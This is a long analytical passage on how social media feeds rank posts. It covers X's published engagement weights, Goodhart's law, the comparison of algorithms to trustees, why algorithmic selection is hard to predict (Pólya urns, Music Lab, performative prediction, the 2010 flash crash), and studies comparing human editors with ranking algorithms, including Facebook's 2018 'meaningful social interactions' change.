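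Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. Some users instead concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes, since 234 is 468 times 0.5, and X corrected them the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post the chance of a report subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds. But if a viewer had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting post B, its score would fall by 0.234, to just below zero.

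X's staff also set rules that adjust the total. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The system may lift a post by a little-known author to about 15th or 16th place. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, adds that the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

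The weights have continued to change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by the X user Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gives five successive values for "not interested" between August and December 2026: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes are increases in size of exactly 10 per cent. If Mick's figures are right, it looks more like somebody adjusted the weight by hand than like a machine fitted it to data.

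Between 2023 and 2026, X handed its algorithm the job of deciding which facts about a post and a reader are relevant, but continued to decide how much each reaction counts. It also still uses a fair number of rules of thumb, although it says it has removed most of them. This account relies on what X has published, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it discloses.

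### Why the score departs from the purpose

Operators value replies only as a proxy for something a system cannot count, such as a worthwhile conversation, which replies often accompany. Facebook made a similar assumption about conversation in 2018. But a ranking system optimizes for the proxy even when it does not reflect what operators want.

Suppose post A is a clinic's notice of its new opening hours and post B is the false rumour about the local doctor. People like the notice and argue about the rumour. With replies weighted 5, the rumour comes first, because the formula has no term for whether a post is true. If seeing the notice first would have been worth 5 to a reader on some scale, and seeing the rumour first is worth −2, the reader's agency loss is 7. The company's loss may be zero if it cares only about keeping people in the app and arguments do that, so how badly the feed performed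 depends on whose interests are measured.

Choosing only the highest scores makes the problem worse. A proxy such as the number of replies may work reasonably well across all posts but fail at the top of the feed. The reader sees only a few posts out of 1,500, and a post can score that high because it is unusually good or because it is unusually provocative. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

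Li and Gao find another fault in the formula. Because it adds up the chances of different reactions, a large enough chance of one can make up for the absence of any other. They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotations as thoughtful ones. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources, and 46.4 per cent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. Low-credibility posts therefore benefit when likes can make up for missing replies.

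They then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two groups of posts, and sometimes widened it. The gap narrowed when they added a gate that reduced a post's score unless the system predicted enough thoughtful responses. Under such a rule, no number of expected likes could fully compensate for post A's low chance of a reply.

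The result suggests that an operator can choose its weights carefully and still use the wrong kind of formula. But it depends on replies being thoughtful. Typing "liar" under a post also counts as a reply, and in the example the rumour is the post that would pass the gate. Li and Gao also judge credibility by the website a post links to, so their simulation cannot show how the gate would treat a false claim posted without a link.

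Some proxies depart further from what readers want because they record involuntary behaviour. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula did not appear to count how long a user paused over a post. He expected that rewarding pauses would promote rubbish that people cannot help staring at. X's 2026 model does predict the length of these pauses, and JOPR reports a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 expected seconds count as much as a like that is certain to happen. The effect may be small, but people at X decided to include pause time, and they could remove it without retraining anything.

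An operator can improve its proxies, for instance by giving more weight to "not interested", which is closer to a reader's considered opinion than a pause is. But a better proxy only reduces the agency loss, because the system has no record of what the reader would have wanted on reflection.

### How far an algorithm is like a trustee

Just and Latzer compare algorithms to members of parliament and public broadcasters, and write that they act "in a trustee-mode". Political theorists distinguish trustees from delegates. A delegate votes as the constituents instruct, while a trustee uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would use his own judgement. The comparison is apt in one respect, because nobody tells the feed where to put every post, just as nobody tells a member of parliament how to vote on every amendment.

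People give trustees this freedom because they expect a trustee to understand the purpose of the job, owe loyalty to those it serves, and be able to give reasons for decisions, and because a trustee may suffer for bad ones.

Understanding the purpose matters most when instructions go wrong. A member of parliament who sees that a housing subsidy is only raising rents can conclude that it has failed, even if the money was spent exactly as the law required. The weighted formula can't support such a conclusion because it contains a number for replies but nothing about what the replies were for. When authors began fishing for replies, people at X had to notice that the reply weight was no longer serving its purpose. According to Mick, X introduced labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, and the predicted replies to a labelled post are not supposed to count. Mick could not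 confirm that X had started excluding them.

A trustee's duty of loyalty settles whose interests come first. An algorithm has no interests of its own and applies whatever answer the operator has built in, so any conflict of interest belongs to the company. When Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers, it favoured its customers over its readers. JOPR also found that X's current system can rearrange posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear next to suitable material. A public broadcaster that did these things would be expected to justify them.

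The ability to give reasons is harder to assess. In one way the formula is more open than an editor, because an engineer can report that a post came first because it had a reply probability of 0.04 and a weight of 5. X has taken steps to let users do this themselves. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 the company said it wanted people to be able to find out "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". It began testing a tool that shows users the labels limiting their posts' visibility, and its head of product suggested that users put the code and their account data into a language model.

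However, such an explanation gives only the probability. If the doctor asks why the rumour came first, "because people were likely to reply" is true, but it does not justify the choice. She wants to know why likely replies were a good enough reason to show it, and only the people who set the weight can tell her.

A ranking model is not exposed to sanction in the way a member of parliament is. Voters can remove the member, who usually wants to keep the seat, but being replaced by X is no loss to the model.

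The ranking algorithm has only some of the trustee's qualities: discretion and a partial ability to explain its results. This does not refute Just and Latzer's narrower point that algorithms choose within a range, since they do not claim that algorithms have a trustee's duties. But it does make parliamentarians a misleading comparison. A closer one is a council surveyor who estimates how damp each flat is so that the housing office can enter the figures in its points system. The surveyor's estimates determine who gets repairs first, but the council decided how much damp matters. If the feed has a trustee, it is the operator, which understands the purpose, can give reasons and can suffer consequences. Whether the operator also owes its readers loyalty is a matter of law and politics.

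### Delegating judgement and delegating results

An editor who puts a flood on the front page makes a judgement about that story. When a company uses a formula instead, people at the company make a general judgement in advance about what likes, replies and reports are worth, and the algorithm applies it to millions of particular cases. The editor's judgement is not passed on to the algorithm, because no step in the calculation corresponds to it. A rumour about a doctor can therefore reach half a town without anyone having considered whether it should.

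People often settle moral questions in advance by rule without giving up moral judgement. A hospital, for example, may use a points system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The nurse who applies the points also sees the patients, and can call the doctor when someone with a low score turns grey. The formula behind a feed also contains human judgement, but nobody is there to correct it in a particular case before it determines what the feed shows.

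Even the general judgement may be hard to infer from the weights. X gives a report a weight of −234, which is 468 times the size of the weight on a like, partly because reports are so rare that a smaller weight would have no effect. The number therefore combines X's opinion of how much reports matter with a correction for their rarity, and a reader of the published weights cannot separate the two.

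Language models come closer to receiving the judgement itself. X's May 2026 notes describe a service that sorts posts into categories, detects spam and enforces policies. Deciding whether a post is abusive, or whether a question is honest or bait for replies, means applying a value-laden word to a particular case. Human moderators do the same, so the model now does part of their job, whether or not it understands anything. The instructions for that job are also less open to inspection than the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 release left out Grok's prompts and the trained model. An author whose honest question Grok had labelled as spam therefore could not have checked the instructions X had given for identifying it.

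## Why is algorithmic selection hard to predict?

Even if X published the trained model and Grok's prompts, nobody could calculate tomorrow's ranking, because it depends on things that have not happened yet. The same is true of a newspaper's front page, so Just and Latzer need another reason why an algorithm's selection should be harder to predict than an editor's. There are four possible reasons: nobody writes the rules by hand any more, the output changes the later input, creators and advertisers adapt to the ranking, and algorithms react to one another.

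### Rules that nobody wrote

An engineer who writes the rule "show newer posts first" knows what it will do with a post of any age. A learned rule comes from records of past behaviour, and several rules may fit the same records. Suppose a feed's records show that people replied only to questions, and that all the questions were posted in the evening and everything else during the day. A rule that favours questions fits these records perfectly, and so does one that favours evening posts. The two rules would treat a question posted at eight in the morning differently, but tests on the old records cannot show which one the system has learned.

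Engineers cannot check every case. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a post and its reader can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them all at a thousand combinations a second would take more than 35,000 years. Twitter's 2023 model used several thousand pieces of information, far more than fifty.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, share Just and Latzer's view that specialists often do not understand the systems they design, but they do not measure this either. On 20 January 2026, the day X released its rebuilt ranking code, X's owner, Elon Musk, came close to illustrating this view when he wrote: "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements". According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, users of all political leanings complained that far fewer people were seeing their posts. But such complaints are weak evidence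 of unpredictability, because any change in ranking reduces the audience for some users' posts, and a company may foresee and accept that.

A rule can be predictable even if nobody can read it. Before releasing a new model, an operator can run it on yesterday's posts and see what it would have shown. This test is less useful for predicting what readers will do next, because yesterday's clicks came from people who saw the old model's ranking.

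### A known rule with an unknown result

The Pólya urn shows how much difference feedback can make. In the original version, someone draws a coloured ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. The same process can describe clicks on two equally good posts, A and B, that start with one click each. Each new click goes to a post with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. If A gets the first new click, it has two of the three clicks, and its chance of getting the next one rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

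| Next two clicks | Probability | A's total out of four |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3 |
| A, then B | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 |
| B, then A | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 |
| B, then B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 |

A therefore has a one-in-three chance each of finishing with one, two or three clicks. The possible outcomes are also equally likely for any number of new clicks, n. Each particular order in which A gets k of them has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability that A gains k clicks, which is 1/(n+1) for every k. After a thousand new clicks, A is as likely to have gained 3 as 500 or 997. In the long run, its share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

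If readers ignored the counts and chose by coin toss, A's share after a thousand clicks would have a 95 per cent chance of being between 47 and 53 per cent. In the urn, that chance is about 6 per cent. The urn's rule is simple and already known, so publishing it would not help anyone predict the result.

Most of the uncertainty disappears early, though. If A has 70 of the first 100 clicks, its final share will very probably be between 60 and 80 per cent. A forecast made an hour after the post appears is therefore much more accurate than one made beforehand.

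### Eight histories of the same songs

Real people have opinions about what they click on, so the urn may exaggerate. To find out, researchers would have to run the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the participants came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

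A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Participants in these worlds also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports two experiments that displayed songs differently. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside the titles in the eight worlds. In the second, the songs in those worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Participants had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50 per cent chance in the second.

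In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who saw no counts. The researchers measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 across those of the second. Among people who saw no counts in the second experiment, it was 0.19.

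The researchers measured unpredictability by taking the difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and in another, then averaging over songs and pairs of worlds. For a baseline, they repeatedly split the people who had seen no counts into two random halves and compared those. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine, Watts described one song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. Quality still mattered, as songs popular with people who saw no counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well.

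Sorting the songs by popularity raised unpredictability by about 50 per cent, although this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The share of female participants also rose between the experiments, from 36 to 74 per cent, because the researchers recruited from different parts of the same website, but they doubted that this mattered much. In a third experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, visible counts again increased both inequality and unpredictability. Unpredictability was lower than in the second experiment, perhaps because these participants listened to twice as many songs and so were less likely to miss good ones.

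Popularity counts can influence which songs become popular even if the counts are false at first. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, although the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Music Lab is good evidence that feedback makes the success of a single item less predictable. It is weaker evidence about modern feeds, because it used simple popularity rankings that did not adapt to individual listeners. Personalisation could reduce the effect by matching songs to tastes, or it could create many small audiences, each with its own early favourites.

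### Predictions that move their target

A feed that learns has another kind of feedback, because its predictions affect the behaviour it later learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will watch a video. Without any influence from the prediction they would watch for μ minutes on average. But the site displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer, so a prediction of θ moves the average to μ + εθ. The number ε is the strength of the feedback. When the site retrains on the new data, its next prediction is

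θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

If μ is 2 minutes and the first prediction is also 2, the predictions develop as follows.

| Feedback | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| ε = −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| ε = 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.28 | 10.74 | grows without limit |

If ε is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at μ/(1−ε), where retraining no longer changes them. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable. If ε is above 1, each retraining moves the prediction further from that point. On a real site the prediction would eventually stop moving, at least because videos have a limited length, but this formula cannot show where. A negative ε suits traffic forecasts, since drivers who hear about a jam avoid it.

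Anyone who knows μ and ε can predict the whole sequence, so the difficulty is knowing ε accurately enough. With μ at 2, the prediction settles at 20 minutes if ε is 0.90 and at 40 if it is 0.95. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two retrainings can be enough to calculate ε. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.5, so ε is 0.5/1. This works only if the feedback and people's underlying interest stay the same between retrainings. Otherwise, the ratio reflects those changes as well as the feedback.

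The site in the first row would look perfectly accurate at 4 minutes, because it predicts 4 minutes and people watch for 4 minutes. Its staff might conclude that they had measured viewers' interest, although the site's own display causes half of that time. An operator could even reduce its prediction errors by steering people. In a coin-tossing example, Perdomo and colleagues show that the model with the smallest average error may exaggerate its forecasts, because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

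Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain conditions. The most important is that a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. That condition fails when a decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose an app warns drivers off a bridge whenever it puts the chance of a jam above one half. The bridge jams unless the app warns drivers to avoid it. If the app retrains on the latest result, its predicted chance of a jam alternates forever between 0 and 1.

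*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the feedback is even slightly above the critical strength, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for this in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the operator choose at random among the successive models that a suitable learning method produces. It proves that such a mixture is stable however people respond to it, meaning that no single model would have fitted the resulting data appreciably better.

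Stability in this sense does not make individual events predictable. In the bridge example, a method that made small adjustments would produce forecasts just above and just below one half. An app that chose among them at random could jam the bridge on about half of all days, but nobody could predict which days.

Even the direction of a long-run effect can be hard to predict. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that regularly retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while total sales became concentrated on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) held people's reliance on recommendations constant and tracked their consumption over time. The variety of what each person consumed fell steadily with every recommender and data set. These findings can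 both be true, since a customer may buy more widely than they would without a recommender and still buy less widely each month. Whether recommenders appear to broaden people's tastes therefore depends on the comparison.

### Creators and advertisers adapt

Viewers mostly change the data without meaning to, but creators and advertisers do it on purpose. After X published its code in May 2026, a programmer used it to build *x-algo*, a "growth toolkit" that scores draft posts and suggests improvements. An author may now include a question in a post because they want an answer or because the toolkit recommended it.

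Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a case of performative prediction. In their simulation of a bank, loan applicants know how the bank scores them and change the features they can, such as their number of open credit lines, but not their age. They change each feature in proportion to its weight in the score, but this does not make them more likely to repay. Creators could respond to a feed in a similar way. Suppose questions are a perfect sign of a good post and deserve a weight of 1 until creators start adding them for effect. If, for each unit of weight, creators add enough fake questions to reduce the signal's value by half a unit, retraining moves the weight from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.625, until it settles at about 0.67. This is the earlier recursion with ε at −0.5. With ε below −1, the weight would swing by larger and larger amounts.

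*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, points out that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change, while other models start from what people want. Models that start from what creators want show that creators may never stop changing what they make, even if they understand the ranking perfectly.

In a hypothetical example, two creators, one established and one new, each post about either a flood or football. Of 100 readers, 60 prefer the flood and 40 prefer football. The feed shows each reader one post, choosing one on the reader's preferred subject if available. If both posts are on the same subject, it shows everybody the established creator's post, which is better made. The table gives the established creator's number of readers first and the newcomer's second.

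| | Newcomer: flood | Newcomer: football |
|---|---|---|
| Established creator: flood | 100, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Established creator: football | 40, 60 | 100, 0 |

The newcomer wants to avoid the established creator's subject, while the established creator wants to cover the same subject as the newcomer, so whatever they choose, one of them would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with the established creator covering the flood 60 per cent of the time and the newcomer 40 per cent. The feed's rule is fixed and public, but it does not determine what either of them will post about tomorrow.

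Advertisers' bids can also cycle. Suppose two advertisers bid for two slots, one that brings 200 clicks and one that brings 100. Each advertiser values a click at £1 and pays its own bid for every click. Each gains by outbidding the other by a penny until the top bid reaches 50p. At 51p, the top slot would bring a profit of £98, while a bid of 1p for the lower slot would bring £99. One advertiser drops to 1p, the other cuts its bid to 2p, and the bids start climbing again. An operator can stop this cycle by changing how it charges, but advertisers will then adapt to the new rule.

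### Algorithms that react to one another

The bidders in this example could easily be programs, in which case algorithms would be adapting to each other. Feeds are also connected through the people who use several of them. A rumour that becomes popular on one site prompts people to search for it on another, and the algorithms on both sites adjust to the extra interest.

Suppose two sites predict interest in the same subject. Each site's next prediction is μ plus 0.6 times its own last prediction and 0.5 times the other site's. Without the other site's influence, either would settle at 2.5μ. If they influence each other and start at the same value, each prediction becomes μ plus 1.1 times the last one, so both grow without limit. If the 0.5 is reduced to 0.3, they settle at 10μ, four times the level either would reach alone. Engineers who tested only their own system could therefore correctly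 report that it was stable but be badly wrong about how it would behave after release.

Connected systems can stabilize. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes work showing that several learners that retrain at the same time do so under suitable conditions, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result on random mixtures to several learners. But an operator may not know how strongly its system is connected to the others, and it cannot retrain its rivals' models.

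The best-known case of algorithms driving one another's behaviour comes from finance. Just and Latzer count algorithmic trading as a form of algorithmic selection, because it allocates money much as advertising software allocates attention. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the American securities and futures regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

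High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes, and some company shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

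How much the selling program contributed is still disputed. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the crash. According to the regulators, though, the selling program followed its instructions exactly. Its users had not foreseen that other programs would inflate the number it relied on. The flash crash shows what can happen when algorithms are connected. Feeds react more slowly than trading programs, however, so the crash can't be used to estimate how often similar events happen in the media. Similar chain reactions can occur in groups of AI agents.

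### What stays predictable

Operators can still predict a good deal under all four mechanisms, particularly when they add up many items. They cannot predict post A's final share of the clicks in a single Pólya urn, but if a site runs 10,000 such pairs, post A will finish with more than 90 per cent in about 1,000 of them. The two creators choose their subjects unpredictably, but over a year the established one will average 76 readers out of 100.

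Music Lab shows the same contrast with real people. Anyone who had seen a few worlds of the second experiment could have forecast roughly how unequal the next would be, but not which song would win. Some changes to the experiment affected inequality more than the songs' average ranks. Between the first two experiments, the typical Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to 0.50, while the average ranks stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. With the older audience, inequality stayed about the same, but the correlation between the average ranks fell to 0.52.

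Whether a feed is predictable therefore depends on what someone wants to predict. Its operator may be able to forecast next month's advertising income quite well, since that depends on billions of views. The doctor in the earlier example cares about one rumour in one town, which is much harder to forecast.

Operators can also weaken the feedback. If both posts in the urn start with 50 clicks instead of one, each will very probably end up with 40 to 60 per cent of the clicks. A site could get a similar effect by showing new posts to some readers in random order before it starts to rank them by popularity.

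Hardt's proposed remedy for systems that retrain is to penalise large predictions. With a penalty of δ, the site divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so the prediction settles at μ/(1+δ−ε) as long as ε is between −(1+δ) and 1+δ. A large enough penalty can make the prediction settle however strong the feedback is. The penalty can also change which video comes first, as in this example with two videos whose feedback differs.

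| | Minutes without feedback (μ) | Feedback (ε) | Prediction with no penalty | Prediction with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 3 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 1.67 |
| Video B | 2 | 0.6 | 5.00 | 1.43 |

Without a penalty, B comes first, although people would watch A for longer if the predictions didn't influence them. With the penalty, A comes first, but both predictions are only half of what people actually watch. This error matters little to a site that only needs the right order, but a good deal to one that sells advertising based on its forecasts. Hardt's proof also assumes that people have some interest that does not depend on the prediction, which is plausible for videos but may not hold for a rumour that people share only because others have.

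### Hits before algorithms

Publishers and record companies were bad at predicting hits long before feeds existed. Salganik and Watts recall that eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million making and marketing singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. By one estimate, major labels lose money on 90 per cent of the artists they sign.

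Salganik and Watts argue that hits are hard to predict because people choose partly by looking at what others have chosen, not because experts have poor judgement. In their view, even an expert who knew everybody's private tastes could not tell which book or song would gain an early lead by chance. If they are right, this source of unpredictability is older than algorithmic selection. Bestseller lists and music charts already showed people what was popular, although they were updated weekly and were the same for every reader.

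An algorithm can strengthen the old effect by updating the list with every click and putting the most popular item where people will see it first. Music Lab's sorted column did both, and unpredictability rose by about 50 per cent, which roughly indicates how much these changes can matter. But that figure compares two ways of displaying songs on the same website, neither of which had an editor.

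## Do editors control outcomes better than the operators of algorithms?

A newspaper editor can put a flood story at the top of the front page, but cannot decide how many people will read it or what they will think of the mayor afterwards. Control over the selection is separate from control over its effects on the audience. Just and Latzer's claim that algorithmic outcomes are less controllable than those of the mass media could be true for only one of these kinds of control.

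People can steer a system without inspecting everything it produces, so seeing the page before her readers do doesn't necessarily give an editor better control over the selection. An operator that wants to show fewer crime stories can lower their scores for every user in an afternoon, while a publisher with the same goal has to persuade a newsroom.

### How editors choose

Most research on editors measures selection. In the best-known study, *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950), David Manning White asked the wire editor of a newspaper in the American Midwest to keep every news agency story he rejected during one week in February 1949 and write down why. The editor, whom White called Mr Gates, used about a tenth of what the agencies sent. Some of his reasons for rejecting stories were personal, such as not caring for suicides or thinking that one man in the news was "too red". White concluded that the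 choice of news is highly subjective, but Mr Gates rejected many stories only because the page was full or another agency had sent a better version.

Later studies found that editors' choices were more routine. Walter Gieber (1956) studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin, who were mostly occupied with getting copy onto the page in time. Charles Whitney and Lee Becker (1982) gave editors a stack of agency stories to choose from. When the stack contained more stories of some kinds than of others, the editors chose in roughly the same proportions, but when it contained equal numbers of each kind, they relied more on their own news values.

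Mr Gates had almost complete control over individual agency stories, since the ones he rejected did not appear. He had much less control over the mix of stories that reached his desk, and his publisher could change the result only through him. If editors largely reproduce the agencies' proportions, someone who knows what the agencies sent can predict the balance of the next day's page fairly well without knowing the editor. This habit may make a newspaper predictable and also hard for its owner to change.

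Editors have much less control over effects. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan randomly assigned people to receive a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, one to the more conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. In *Does the Media Matter?* (2009), they report that both newspapers increased support for the Democratic candidate, and that neither detectably changed political knowledge or turnout. Editors chose what the *Times* printed, yet its new readers moved against its leanings. This is only one election, and a newspaper may want to inform people without changing their votes. But the experiment shows that editors can control everything a newspaper prints and still have an effect that would be hard to predict from its content.

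### Editors and algorithms side by side

Apple News allows a more direct comparison because Apple's staff choose its Top Stories and an algorithm chooses its Trending Stories, in the same app. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, recorded both sections for 62 days in spring 2019, using software that operated a simulated iPhone. They measured only which stories each section showed, because Apple restricts access to data on what people read.

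| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories recorded | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Number of sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Evenness across sources (1 = all equally common) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The editors picked more stories about health care, immigration and foreign affairs, while the algorithm picked more about celebrities and strange deaths. The editors mostly changed their stories in batches at certain times of day. The algorithm's stories changed every 20 minutes on average in a 24-hour test. Personalisation does not explain these differences, because Bandy and Diakopoulos found no sign of it when they compared screenshots from 83 users, or when they set the simulated phone's location to each of the 50 state capitals.

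The audit shows that the selections in the two sections differed, but not which section Apple controlled better, because that depends on what Apple wanted. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, had said that human curation was meant to keep out content designed to enrage people, and the editors' choices fit that aim. If Apple wanted the algorithmic section to show whatever was popular, the algorithm may have worked as intended.

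*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment that measured effects on readers of a German news site. For more than 20 weeks, the experiment randomly varied the home page at each visit. In one version, an editor had ordered all the articles. In the other, the editor's first three articles stayed in place, but an algorithm could fill the fourth position with whichever remaining article the reader was most likely to click on.

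The algorithm's choices increased clicks on the fourth position by about 4 per cent on average. The gain depended on how much personal data the algorithm had. Readers with about 50 visits clicked 18.5 per cent more often on its choices than on the editor's, but with little personal data it did worse than the editor. It also did worse on days with surprising news. For one week a coding error stopped it from receiving new personal data, and readers again clicked less often on its choices than on the editor's.

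On ordinary days, the site could increase clicks more reliably with the algorithm than with an editor. But the test favoured the algorithm, because clicks were its only objective and the editor had others too. The algorithm also made readers' choices less varied as they visited more often, which the site had not asked for. An editor given the same single objective might have caused similar side effects, but the experiment did not test that.

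Some newsrooms that adopted personalisation have kept or regained control over the most important choices. The German site protected the top three positions. Editors at the Swedish daily *Svenska Dagbladet* rate each story's news value and how long it should last, and an algorithm uses the ratings to arrange the front page. *The New York Times* uses algorithms to order parts of its home page, but editors can fix a story in place. These measures all restore control over selection, but readers may still skip a story that an editor has fixed at the top.

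### Facebook's attempt to promote conversation

In 2018 Facebook tried to use its ranking to change how people behaved and felt. It announced in January that it would favour posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri, who was in charge of the feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018) that the aim was to help people connect with one another instead of consuming media in isolation.

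Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that he wanted to improve users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that the company also wanted to address a decline in engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

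The company needed to quantify meaningfulness in a little over a month. According to Metz's CNN article on the same documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and examined how extra likes and comments affected how much people posted. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Accepting an event invitation earned 15 points according to Metz, or 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz.

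A comment could count as significant if it had at least five different words, so "You are an idiot, doctor" would have qualified. Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were. For strangers it was 0.3, so a stranger's insult was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, or nine times as much as a like at its full value. The survey had found that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. The multipliers reflected this, but they were the same for friendly and hostile comments.

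The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Comments fell more slowly, and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved. It is unclear whether people spent less time there. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, but Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018) gave an early estimate of a 5 per cent fall, but it appeared less than three weeks after the January announcement, too soon to show much about the effect of the new ranking.

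The effect on the quality of conversation was worse. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had deteriorated. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts did best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent.

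These accounts do not measure how much effect the ranking had. They also come from sources with a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own unpleasant campaign. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period followed clashes about Catalan separatism, which could also have contributed to the rise. Still, people in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was amplifying angry voices.

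Facebook's staff did not fully control the selection either. The *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook tried to push down harmful posts by reducing their scores, in some cases by half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a billion points still had 500 million after halving, so it stayed at the top of the feed.

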